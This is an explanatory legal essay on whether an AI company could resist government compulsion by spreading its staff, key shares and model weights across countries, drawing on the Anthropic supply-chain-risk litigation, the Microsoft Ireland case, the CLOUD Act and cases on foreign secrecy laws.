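# Spreading an AI company across countries to resist compulsion by one government

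## How governments compel an AI company, and what spreading it across countries could change

Dispersal means placing the people, files and governing bodies that control an AI model in several countries, so that no single government controls them all. It is meant to resist compulsion, in which a government uses legal orders, penalties, seizure or arrest to force a company or person to hand something over, do something or stop doing something. Banks, email providers and wealthy families have tried versions of dispersal for decades. AI companies have little experience with it, although one has recently faced a good deal of compulsion.

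An AI company's home state is the country where it is incorporated and has most of its staff, money and chips. A host state is any other country where it has people, assets, data or customers.

### Weights, keys and an example company

Much of the argument is about model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. They are stored as a large file that fits on ordinary disk drives, and anyone with a usable copy and enough chips can run the model without help from the company that trained it.

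A company can encrypt the file so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read it. It can also split the key among several people, so that a minimum number of them must take part to open the file. A keyholder is a person or body whose key, or share of a key, is used to decrypt the weights or approve their use.

Encryption protects stored copies of a model, but to answer a question the model has to be loaded into the memory of working chips, normally in decrypted form. A copy already running in a data centre is therefore largely exposed to whoever controls the building and the machines, even if the keyholders are in another country and don't consent.

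The examples from here on all use one invented company, a Delaware corporation with most of its staff and chips in the United States. Five people hold shares of the key to its weights, one each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Switzerland and Japan, and any three of them can unlock the weights. American police can therefore reach only one keyholder in person, and the other four could still unlock the weights if that one were in jail.

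### What governments want, and how they press for it

A government might want the model's weights so that it can run the model on its own machines, study it, or find out what a rival could do with it. It might leave the weights where they are but want the model's restrictions changed so that it stops refusing certain tasks. It might also want to direct how the model is used, giving its own agencies priority, or to have the model shut down. Only the first of these demands requires the company to hand over a file. Changing the restrictions and directing the model's use usually require the company's continuing work, because newer models soon make a seized copy outdated.

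The most familiar instrument is an order to disclose information, such as a subpoena or a search warrant, which in many countries can come with a ban on telling anyone. An order to act goes further because it forces the company's staff to do something, such as retrain a model or serve a particular customer first. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence, but it is far from clear that the Act covers a demand to retrain a model or to drop its terms of use. An order to stop needs the least cooperation and can take effect fastest. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, took its two newest models offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, as Roytburg reported in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026).

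Governments can also act without the company's consent. They can seize servers, freeze bank accounts or take over web domains, and a government that seizes a data centre gets the chips and whatever is running on them. They can also put pressure on individuals. Courts can punish executives and engineers, as well as the company, for contempt if they disobey an order. The fines or jail time often continue until they comply, and an engineer with a mortgage may give in long before the company does. Governments can also withdraw contracts and licences without ordering the company to do anything.

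Outright nationalisation is probably the least likely of these, because a government that can combine two or three of the others gets most of what it wants without having to run an AI company.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026, the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the best-documented case of commercial pressure on an AI company. The department (which now calls itself the Department of War) had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest chronology in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

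In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the department typed into the model.

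On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, the department would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. These were odd threats to make together, because the first implied that the company was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Judge Lin later counted the combination against the government. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

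The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. Anthropic received the formal designation, dated March 3, on March 4. In court the government claimed much less than Hegseth had announced. Justice Department lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. A threat can therefore influence customers for weeks before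 anyone establishes its legal limits.

The stated grounds came mostly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary of the department. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted an approval role in operational decisions, and had become hostile through the press, and that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an actual operation. All the evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contradicted the first claim. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the department's systems, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" that model. It can only train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before use.

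The litigation has produced two opposite results because Hegseth invoked two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court. One designation rests on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a military procurement law, and the other on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain security act, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). On August 27 Judge Lin struck down the first designation, ruling that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and went beyond what the statute allows. She also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

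The majority's reasoning matters for any company that is considering keeping a veto over its models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as holding that the definition of supply-chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good motives are no defence. The judges responded to the point that Anthropic cannot interfere with a deployed model by saying that the department needs new versions and cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the statute as aimed at deliberate subversion and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between giving way and being designated a supply-chain risk.

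The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work, as Huamani explained in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, but the designation stands for now. On November 20 Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that he thought the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

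The pressure failed in the narrow sense that Anthropic kept both restrictions. But Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, and by mid-June the department was saying it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers.

The dispute did not depend on where the weights were, because the Pentagon already had working copies of Claude. It wanted permission to use them as it liked and a supply of future versions on the same terms, and it pressed for both through customers in the home state. Keyholders in Switzerland and Japan would not have prevented that, and might well have made things worse. The government argued, according to Axios's *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), that a supplier with Anthropic's views might cut off access at any time. That argument would be easier to make against a supplier that needed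 consent from people in Zurich and Tokyo to release a new version, and on the majority's reading the arrangement's honourable purpose would not matter.

### Where a state's authority comes from

Anthropic is an American company, so the United States' jurisdiction over it was not in question. When a company spreads across countries, the question of who has jurisdiction arises for each part of it, and states claim jurisdiction on several grounds.

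Territory is the simplest basis for a state's authority, which covers the people, buildings and machines inside its borders. For the example company, this gives the United States authority over the chips, most of the staff and one keyholder. Nationality follows a person abroad. An American court can subpoena a US citizen who lives in Zurich and fine one who ignores it, so if the Swiss keyholder is also a US citizen, the United States has some authority over that keyholder too. Presence lets a state make demands of a foreign company that has an office or does business there, which is how host states gain authority over the company. A state may also claim authority through control of a supplier. If the chips in a Japanese data centre depend on American technology, the United States can attach conditions to their sale and use, wherever they are.

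A state can claim authority over much more than it can physically reach. An American judge may order something done in Switzerland, but US marshals cannot go there and do it without Swiss consent. Spreading a company across countries rarely removes the home state's legal claim, but it can force that state either to work through another government or to pressure the part of the company still at home until someone abroad complies.

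Under the control test, American courts require a party to produce documents and data in its possession, custody or control, wherever they are held. Courts differ on what counts as control: some require a legal right to obtain the material on demand, and others only the practical ability to get it.

Suppose a court orders the example company to produce its weights. If the five keyholders are employees who must follow instructions, the company controls the key in any ordinary sense, and the judge can order the Delaware corporation to instruct them to comply. If they are independent and free to refuse, the company has a much better argument that it cannot comply. But it has then given control of its most valuable asset to five people who can also refuse its requests when no court is involved.

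### Three aims that pull against each other

"Protecting the model from the government" can mean at least three things: preventing the government from obtaining the weights, preventing it from shutting the model down, or ensuring that someone outside its reach learns of its demand. People often treat these as one goal, but a measure that serves one can undermine another.

Requiring more keyholders to agree makes a stored model harder to seize but easier to shut down. If the example company raised the number from three to five, the United States would need the cooperation of all four people abroad to open a stored copy. But any one of the five governments could then lock the company out of its own stored model by detaining a single keyholder, and losing a keyholder to a heart attack could have the same effect. If the company lowered the number to one, it would be very hard to lock out, but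 any of the five governments could open the model by pressuring one resident.

Requiring three of the five keyholders to unlock the weights is a compromise. It is slightly worse than it looks because the American, British and Canadian keyholders can unlock them without the other two, and their governments' intelligence services have worked closely together since the 1940s.

Spare copies raise the same problem. If the company keeps a second copy running in Japan, an American order to switch off the data centres at home no longer ends the model's existence. But Japan can now seize a working copy, and thieves have a second building to try. A company frightened only of seizure might go to the other extreme and arrange for its keyholders to destroy their shares when a demand arrives. Assuming no decrypted copy survives elsewhere, that defeats a government that wants the weights. A government that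 wanted the model gone could achieve it by sending a letter. (Destroying material after a court has demanded it is also a good way for a keyholder to go to prison.)

Getting word out is the easiest of the three aims because it requires no key. A director in Geneva who expects a call every week, and who knows what to do when it doesn't come, might be enough. The example company's key arrangement also provides some notice. Nobody can open a stored copy without three keyholders, so at least two people outside the United States must learn that something is happening. The arrangement gives no warning if agents copy the weights from running machines in Virginia, or if a secret order binds the American engineers who maintain those machines. An engineer who tells the Geneva director anyway may be committing a crime. Once the keyholder in London knows that the US government wants the model, the British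 government can find out too, and may decide it wants a copy.

Most of these safeguards don't protect against an order to change the model's behaviour. The engineers who would do the retraining are in the United States, and so is the decrypted copy they work on every day. The four keyholders abroad could block the change only if the company had already required their approval before any new version goes into service.

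## Storing material abroad: the Microsoft Ireland case and the CLOUD Act

Despite the control test, an AI company might hope that a judge would not order it to hand over weights stored on a server in another country. Microsoft argued for more than four years that it did not have to hand over one customer's emails stored in Ireland. It lost twice and then won on appeal, but Congress rewrote the statute before the Supreme Court could rule. The case is the nearest thing to a precedent for storing model weights abroad, and it gives an AI company little reason to expect that doing so would protect them.

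### The warrant and the emails in Dublin

On December 4, 2013, James Francis, a federal magistrate judge in New York, issued a warrant for the contents of an MSN email account, after finding probable cause to believe that someone was using it for drug trafficking. The government served the warrant on Microsoft at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Microsoft handed over the account data it kept in the United States. The emails were stored in Dublin, and Microsoft asked the judge to quash, or cancel, the part of the warrant that covered them.

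Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin because mail loads faster from a nearby server, according to the Second Circuit's later opinion on appeal, *Microsoft v. United States* (2016). It assigned customers to data centres by the country they entered when they signed up, which it didn't verify. After moving an account to Dublin, it deleted the emails from its American servers. A wholly owned subsidiary ran the Dublin data centre, but staff at some of Microsoft's American offices could use a database program to collect a customer's emails from any of the company's servers without help from anyone in Ireland.

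The warrant was issued under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on when the government can make email and computing companies disclose their customers' data. Investigators can get basic account details with a subpoena, but they need a warrant to read most messages without telling the customer, which means persuading a judge that there is probable cause. Microsoft argued that warrants traditionally apply only within a country's own territory. An American judge cannot send agents to search an office in Dublin and, in Microsoft's view, could not order Microsoft to search a server there either.

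Judge Francis disagreed. He reasoned that this kind of warrant is a hybrid. A judge has to approve it, as with any search warrant, but the company carries it out itself, as with a subpoena, and a company that receives a subpoena cannot refuse just because the papers are abroad. Chief Judge Loretta Preska upheld his ruling in the summer of 2014 and then held Microsoft in contempt. Microsoft and the government had agreed on the contempt finding to make sure that the appeals court could take the case.

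### Victory on appeal

On July 14, 2016, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, reversed. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. Judge Susan Carney, writing for the court, found no such indication in the 1986 law at issue. The government conceded this point but argued that its use of the law was domestic, because Microsoft would disclose the emails to investigators in the United States.

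To settle that, the judges had to decide what the statute was mainly for, and then where the relevant events would happen. Carney concluded that it mainly protected the privacy of stored messages. Microsoft, acting as the government's agent, would invade that privacy where it seized the emails, in Dublin. If she had decided that the statute was mainly about disclosure to investigators, she would have reached the opposite result on the same facts. The result depended heavily on one judgement about the statute's purpose, which helps explain why so many other judges disagreed with her.

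The government also relied on older cases in which courts had used subpoenas to reach papers abroad. In 1983 the Second Circuit had made Marc Rich, a Swiss commodities trading company, produce its overseas business records for an American tax investigation. The court distinguished that case because Marc Rich had to turn over its own records, whereas Microsoft was holding a customer's emails. An AI company's weights are its own property, like Marc Rich's records, so even while Microsoft's victory was good law, it would have given little or no protection to a developer that stored its weights in Dublin.

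Judge Gerard Lynch (2016) voted for the same result but thought the case very close. He noted that Microsoft staff in Redmond could comply "without ever leaving their desks", and he doubted that the location of a computer file means much. He also rejected the idea that the case was about privacy, because the government had already met the standard that would let agents break into a house and search the filing cabinets. He saw the remaining question as whether Microsoft could defeat a justified demand by choosing to store the emails in another country, a choice it could reverse whenever that suited its business.

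Lynch thought the customer's nationality ought to matter more than the server's location, though nobody in court knew the customer's nationality. Ireland would have a real grievance if the United States took an Irish citizen's mail from a server in Ireland, but much less of one if the customer was an American who had lied about living there. He sided with Microsoft because Congress had never considered the problem, but he had no "illusion that the result should even be regarded as a rational policy outcome" and urged Congress to consider it.

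The government asked the full court to rehear the case, but the judges split four to four on January 24, 2017, which left the ruling in place. They agreed that Congress should revisit the 1986 law, according to a summary by the law firm Patterson Belknap, *Sharply Divided Circuit Denies Government's En Banc Petition in Microsoft Appeal*. Judge Carney (2017) answered the dissenters with the example of an Irish email company that has a branch in the United States and an Irish citizen who opens an account with it in Ireland. On the dissenters' reasoning, an American warrant served on the branch would be a purely domestic matter, even if obeying it broke Irish law. Other governments could then claim the same power over Americans' emails.

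Carney also pointed out that nothing in the record suggested Microsoft had chosen its storage locations to avoid legal orders. A company that put its weights in Zurich to resist American compulsion could not say the same, and the government might well use its board minutes as evidence of that motive. The control test does not formally depend on motive, but judges have a good deal of discretion over penalties and over how much to defer to foreign law. They would probably be less lenient toward a company that had planned the conflict between the two countries' laws.

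### Google's moving files

Carney's reasoning depends on the emails being in a specific place. Google's storage system made that hard to establish, and a federal court in Pennsylvania had to address the problem ten days after the Second Circuit declined to rehear Microsoft's case.

The dispute concerned two warrants from August 2016. The suspects lived in the United States, and investigators believed they had committed their crimes there. Google's network split some customer files into pieces and moved them automatically between data centres in different countries to keep the service fast and reliable. Parts of a single file could be in several countries at once, and they could move after a judge signed a warrant but before agents served it. Only a team of Google employees in the United States had authority to collect this material for the police. Google produced what it could confirm was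 on American servers and withheld the rest, relying on the Second Circuit's decision.

On February 3, 2017, Magistrate Judge Thomas Rueter ordered Google to produce everything. He started from the Second Circuit's premise that the statute protects privacy, and asked when anyone's privacy would be invaded. Under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches and seizures, a seizure is a meaningful interference with someone's possession of their property. When Google copies a file from a foreign server to California, the account holder can still read or delete the email. Google also routinely moves the same files without asking anyone. Rueter therefore found no seizure abroad. A search is an invasion of a reasonable expectation of privacy, and in his view that would happen in Pennsylvania, when FBI agents opened the copies there.

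He also worried that Google's position would leave investigators with no practical way to get its files. Investigators usually seek evidence from abroad through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to obtain the evidence under its own law. With Google's files, they would not know which government to ask, and even if they guessed right, nobody in that country would have access to the data. District Judge Juan Sánchez upheld the order that August.

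Developers already store large models as many separate files, so spreading the pieces across five countries would not be hard. The Google ruling suggests that doing so would weaken a company's position in court. Microsoft could point to a single building in Ireland, a country with a functioning legal system, and the Irish government had filed a brief reserving its interests and offering to consider a treaty request quickly. No government is likely to do that for a piece of a model that may leave the country within hours. The company would also still control the weights if its engineers in California could reassemble them with one command.

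Rueter's ruling bound no other court, and the judges in the Microsoft case had not considered data stored in pieces, as he had. Congress soon made the argument about location unnecessary, so his reading of the statute did not matter for long.

### The CLOUD Act and its location rule

The Supreme Court agreed in October 2017 to hear the Microsoft case. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the U.S. Department of Justice had asked whether an American email provider must disclose messages that it controls but has chosen to store abroad. The justices heard argument in February 2018. Before they ruled, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act) as part of a spending bill, and President Trump signed it on March 23.

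A week later the government obtained a new warrant for the same emails under the amended law. This made the case moot, so on April 17 the Supreme Court dismissed it and vacated the Second Circuit's judgment. The Court never decided whether the 1986 law, before the amendment, covered emails stored in Dublin.

The central provision of the U.S. Congress' *CLOUD Act* (2018), now 18 U.S.C. § 2713, requires providers to preserve, back up or disclose customers' communications and records in their "possession, custody, or control", regardless of whether the material is "within or outside of the United States". This provision added the control test to the statute that Microsoft had fought over. It also defeats Google's argument, because it no longer matters where any shard is stored.

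The sentence does not define who counts as being in control. When a foreign subsidiary holds the data, the answer depends on the facts, and the court must also have jurisdiction over the company it orders to produce the data. Microsoft's Dublin subsidiary was no obstacle because Microsoft could retrieve the emails from Redmond without the subsidiary's help. A parent company that could not access the data would have a stronger case for refusing an order. The data trustee model tries to create that situation by giving sole access to an independent company abroad.

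### The motion to quash

Section 2703(h) of the Act gives providers a narrow way to object when an American demand would make them break foreign law. A provider has 14 days from receiving the demand to file a motion, unless the government agrees to an extension or the court allows one. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a "United States person" and does not live in the United States, and that complying would create a material risk of violating the law of a "qualifying foreign government". Only a country with a CLOUD Act agreement in force can qualify, and its law must give providers similar rights to object.

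The judge can then cancel or change the demand only on finding that three conditions hold:

- disclosure would cause the provider to violate the qualifying government's law;
- the interests of justice, given all the circumstances, require relief;
- the customer is neither a United States person nor a resident.

To decide whether the interests of justice require quashing or modifying the order, the judge weighs factors such as each government's interests, the penalties the provider faces abroad, how important the data is to the investigation, and whether investigators could get it in a less damaging way. While the provider's motion is pending, it must preserve the data but usually doesn't have to hand it over.

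Section 2703(h)(5) lets a provider bound by a secrecy order tell a qualifying foreign government that a demand exists, if the demand concerns the messages of that country's national or resident. American law rarely lets a company alert another state to an American order. This exception could help a foreign customer, but not an American AI company whose own data the U.S. government wants.

### The agreements in force

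The other half of the Act covers requests from foreign governments to American providers. Many providers used to refuse foreign police who asked for customers' messages, because American law restricted disclosure, and the police then had to use the slow treaty process. The Act lets the United States make agreements that remove this legal barrier, so that a British order, for example, can go straight to an American provider. Any duty to obey the order comes from British law rather than the agreement, and Britain has to enforce it.

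Congress requires the attorney general to certify that the other country respects the rule of law and protects privacy, and no court can review that decision. Foreign orders must concern serious crime, name a specific person, account or device, and be open to review by a judge or other independent authority. They may not intentionally target Americans or anyone located in the United States, and the foreign government may not collect data at the US government's request.

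Only two countries have completed the process in eight years. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect on October 3, 2022, and the one with Australia in January 2024, according to PolicyRisk, a website on legal and policy risks. The U.S. Department of Justice's official list, *CLOUD Act Resources*, has only a heading for Canada and announcements of talks with the European Union. Each agreement expires after five years unless the parties renew it, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare, and the British one was first renewed in November 2024. By October 2024, Britain had sent American providers 20,142 requests under its agreement, according to a Justice Department figure cited in *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, a March 2026 report.

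Of the four foreign countries where the example company has keyholders, only the United Kingdom has an agreement, so only British law could even in principle support the special motion to quash. But the agreement exists largely to remove conflicts between British and American law, so Britain is also where a provider is least likely to need the motion. For Canada, Switzerland and Japan, a provider has to rely on comity, the respect that courts give to other countries' laws, under older rules that the Act did not change.

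### How much the Act changed

*Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a U.S. Department of Justice white paper on the CLOUD Act, argues that the Act gave investigators no new authority and only restored what everyone had understood before 2016. This argument has some merit. By the department's account, the Second Circuit was the first court to read the 1986 law as excluding data abroad, and many other American courts declined to follow it. But Congress's own findings in the Act state that investigators were "being impeded by the inability to access data stored outside the United States", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they already had this power. The Act reversed the leading decision in New York but confirmed what judges were already doing in much of the rest of the country.

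More importantly, the U.S. Department of Justice says that other countries claim the same power. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which had more than 60 members by 2019, requires each of them to let its authorities order people to hand over data. Its Article 18(1)(a) covers "a person in its territory" and "specified computer data in that person's possession or control", with no exception for data stored elsewhere. The department lists sixteen countries that assert authority over data abroad, including Canada, France, Ireland and the United Kingdom. Ireland's inclusion makes Dublin less attractive as a refuge.

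Article 18(1)(a) is also broader than the CLOUD Act because it applies to any person, whether or not they run a communications service. It covers computer data, which clearly includes a file of model weights. Under the convention's explanatory report, a person controls data if they can "freely control production of the data" from inside the country. All five of the example company's countries are members. So if staff at a London office can download the weights from a server in Virginia, British police might be able to order that office to produce them in a criminal investigation. Giving a foreign office access to the weights can therefore expose them to that country's government even if no copy is stored there. A lone keyholder in London is in a different position, because one share of a key can't open anything by itself.

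Foreign governments have not found the comparison with their own laws very reassuring. EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law*, citing Reuters, reports that on November 23, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio instructed American diplomats to defend the Act against what he called misconceptions. Rubio complained that governments were citing the Act to shut American cloud companies out of sensitive work, and named French certification rules and a proposed European Union law. His talking points stressed that companies can go to court and that Chinese law gives them no such chance. European buyers have begun to ask who operates a system and who manages its encryption keys, as well as where the servers are, which are sensible questions about an American company after the CLOUD Act.

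### Weights the company owns

The Act covers companies that let customers communicate or that offer the public computer storage or processing. It applies to the data they hold for or about those customers. The Justice Department's examples are email providers, mobile phone companies, social media platforms and cloud storage services. An AI company's own weights are not communications, and they do not obviously pertain to any customer. If the example company keeps a copy on its own servers in Japan, a warrant under the Stored Communications Act is probably the wrong way to get it.

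That is bad for the company, because the Stored Communications Act limits the government as well as helping it. Under the Act, investigators must show probable cause before they can demand most messages in secret. For material outside the Act, prosecutors can use an ordinary grand jury subpoena, which requires no such showing and already reaches a company's own records abroad. Lynch quoted a 1968 decision in which his court called this power "no longer open to doubt", provided that the court has jurisdiction over whoever controls the material. A Delaware corporation headquartered in the United States would have little basis for disputing jurisdiction.

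Subpoenas exist to gather evidence, and grand jury secrecy rules restrict what prosecutors can do with it. Prosecutors investigating whether a company had lied about a model's safety tests could plausibly demand the weights, or at least a chance to run the model. But the Defense Department could not properly use a grand jury to get the model for its own use. It would have to rely on the Defense Production Act or the president's emergency economic powers, and it is uncertain whether either could force a company to hand over weights. Export controls apply earlier, because they can prevent the company from sending the copy to Japan at all.

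The Pentagon and the Commerce Department put pressure on Anthropic without needing the CLOUD Act. The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* reports that in the summer of 2026 American diplomats were already answering foreign complaints about an American "kill switch". The complaints were about Washington's efforts to control AI companies' models.

Storing material abroad still protects it from a raid, since the Act gave FBI agents no right to enter a building in Tokyo. If agents seized every server the example company has in the United States, they would still need help from Japan or the company to get the copy in Japan. A treaty request to Japan can take many months. The company could use that time to fight in court or keep serving customers from abroad, but the government would hold its offices, its bank accounts and most of its staff.

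### Rented servers, customer logs and tuned models

Suppose the example company instead rents storage for its spare copy in the Tokyo data centre of an American cloud provider. The Act applies to the provider because it offers storage to the public, and the AI company is now its customer. With a warrant, the government could order the provider to produce the file from Tokyo, and a secrecy order could stop the provider from telling the AI company. The special motion to quash would not be available, because a corporation formed in the United States is a United States person under the Act and Japan has no agreement with the United States under it.

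Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should seek data from the business itself before its cloud provider, where that is practical and won't compromise the investigation. This gives an AI company some protection, but the guidance is only advice, and prosecutors would have an obvious reason to ignore it if they were investigating the company. Encryption gives more protection, because a provider that has never had the key can hand over only an unreadable file. The CLOUD Act doesn't require providers to decrypt data, though it doesn't stop other laws from requiring it. For a copy in rented storage, keeping the key from the provider matters much more than choosing a foreign data centre.

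AI companies can also be providers. A company that answers questions from the public over the internet is selling computer processing, and it usually stores the conversations. For its agreements with other countries, the U.S. Department of Justice defines a covered provider as a private entity "to the extent" that it lets the public communicate, or process or store computer data. Under that definition, a company can be a provider for its chat service but not for the rest of its business. On that reading, its customer logs fall under the Act, and moving them to Zurich would not protect them from an American warrant.

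Part of the 1986 law covers material that a company holds solely to provide storage or processing to the customer, so it arguably doesn't cover conversation logs that an AI company also uses to train new models. If a court decided that the law didn't cover such logs, customers would lose its protections, and the logs would be no safer from a subpoena.

Customer-tuned models are harder to classify. A bank might pay an AI company to train a version of its model on the bank's documents. The result looks like information that the company holds for a customer, so a warrant for the bank's account might well include it. In many cases, though, the tuned part is a small file of adjustments that the government could not use without the original model, and it is not clear that a warrant for the bank's data would also entitle the government to the company's underlying weights.

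The customer's nationality would matter here, much as Lynch thought it should. If the bank were British and had no residence in the United States, the AI company could tell the British government about the demand. If handing over the tuned model would break British law, the company could also ask an American judge to cancel the order, provided it did so within 14 days. If the bank were Swiss, the company would have neither option under the Act, even with the same model on the same server.

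## When two countries' laws give opposite orders

When a company can't use the CLOUD Act's motion to quash, as with the Swiss bank's tuned model, it has to tell an American judge that obeying the order would be a crime abroad and ask for deference under the older rules of comity. A dispersed AI company might therefore be designed to keep its weights in a country that forbids handing them to foreign governments. An American order to produce the weights would then require the company to break that country's law, and the judge might back down.

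For about seventy years, American judges have heard the argument, mostly from banks, that obeying an order would break another country's law. It sometimes persuades them to reduce the penalty for refusing, but seldom stops them from issuing the order.

### How American judges treat a foreign prohibition

The leading case grew out of the Second World War. The United States had seized assets worth more than $100 million, including about 90% of the shares of an American chemical company, as the property of the German firm I.G. Farben. In 1948 Société Internationale, a Swiss holding company, sued to get them back, claiming to be the real owner. The government suspected it was a front for Farben and wanted its Swiss bank's records. A judge ordered the holding company to produce them, although Swiss law made disclosure a crime. Over several years it persuaded bank customers and Swiss officials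 to release more than 190,000 documents, but it never produced the full set, and the judge dismissed its suit.

In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a court could order a company to produce records despite a Swiss prohibition, because the company still controlled them. The justices thought any other rule would "invite efforts to place ownership of American assets" with firms whose governments guarantee secrecy. But they reversed the dismissal of the company's suit, because it had tried in good faith to comply and fear of prosecution was a "weighty excuse" for not fully complying. The company would still have to prove its ownership without the missing records.

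In September 1981 a grand jury investigating tax and drug offences subpoenaed the Miami office of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for a customer's records in the Bahamas, where disclosure carried up to two years in prison and a $15,000 fine. The bank refused, and the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, ruled against it in *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings* (1982). The court read *Société Internationale* narrowly, as a limit on dismissing a lawsuit when the plaintiff has done its best to comply. It also declined to make prosecutors ask a Bahamian court for permission first, since that would take time and money and might fail.

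A second subpoena followed in March 1983, this time for records in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. A Cayman court ordered the bank not to produce them, and a Florida judge fined it $25,000 for each day it withheld them. The fines reached $1,825,000, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld them in *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings the Bank of Nova Scotia* (1984). It reasoned that a bank that chooses to do business in many countries accepts the risk that their laws will sometimes conflict.

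Most of that fine resulted from the bank's poor search for documents, though lawyers often cite it as the price of obeying a foreign secrecy law. The Bahamian attorney general had permitted disclosure three days before the fines began, and the Cayman governor permitted it three days after they began. Only $100,000 of the total covered the days when the Cayman records were also missing. The bank incurred the rest while its staff failed to find documents in Nassau, many of them in an unlabelled box, that they were by then free to hand over.

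In 1987 the Supreme Court set out the test that most judges now start from. People injured in a plane crash in Iowa had sued two manufacturers owned by the French state. The manufacturers relied on France's blocking statute, a law that forbids people or companies to obey certain foreign orders, and argued that the plaintiffs had to request documents through a treaty. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court*, the justices held that the treaty was optional and that a blocking statute does not remove an American judge's power to order production. They listed five factors for a judge to weigh:

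- how important the documents are to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether there is another way to get it;
- how far refusal would undermine important American interests, and how far disclosure would undermine those of the country where the information is.

Many courts also consider the hardship to the party and whether it has acted in good faith.

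The example company would do badly on nearly all of these if it kept a copy of its weights in Switzerland. The request might be for the weights alone, which would make it very specific. American staff trained them on American chips. The United States could make a treaty request instead, but that would be slow. It would also claim a national security interest, while Switzerland would appear to have little interest in a file that a Delaware corporation had stored there.

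Judges sometimes defer to foreign law. Abbell (1987), in *U.S. Court of Appeals for District of Columbia Differs with 11th Circuit*, described a ruling, apparently written by Robert Bork, that took a "sharply different view" from the Bank of Nova Scotia decisions. The D.C. Circuit refused to punish a bank for obeying the secrecy law of the country where it kept its records. Nobody suspected that bank of wrongdoing, and it had behaved well throughout.

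Three Chinese banks were less successful in U.S. courts in 2019. Prosecutors investigating North Korean finance demanded their records, and none of the banks complied. At the government's request, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia fined each bank $50,000 a day, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision.

Employees can be punished too. In *United States v. First Nat. City Bank* (1968), the Second Circuit upheld a fine of $2,000 a day on a bank for withholding records kept in Germany, and a 60-day jail sentence for one of its officers. The trial judge had found only a "remote and speculative" chance that the bank would have no defence if its customer sued.

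### Conflicts that a company arranges in advance

A dispersed AI company would be in a weaker position than any of these banks, because it would have created the conflict on purpose. The "weighty excuse" in *Société Internationale* applies to a party whose own conduct didn't cause its inability to comply. The government alleged in that case that the company had moved assets before the war to take advantage of Swiss secrecy, and so had "deliberately courted legal impediments" to disclosure. The lower courts had made no finding on this, so the justices left the question open, but they wrote that the allegation would have a "vital bearing" on whether dismissal was justified if the facts supported it.

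Two hypothetical companies keep data in Zurich. One opened an office there in 2015 to serve Swiss hospitals and later received an American order for their records. The other moved its model weights there in 2026 after its lawyers had looked for a country with a suitable criminal statute. The same Swiss law may apply to both, but the first company can show good faith and real hardship. The second would have to explain why a judge should protect it from a hardship it deliberately took on.

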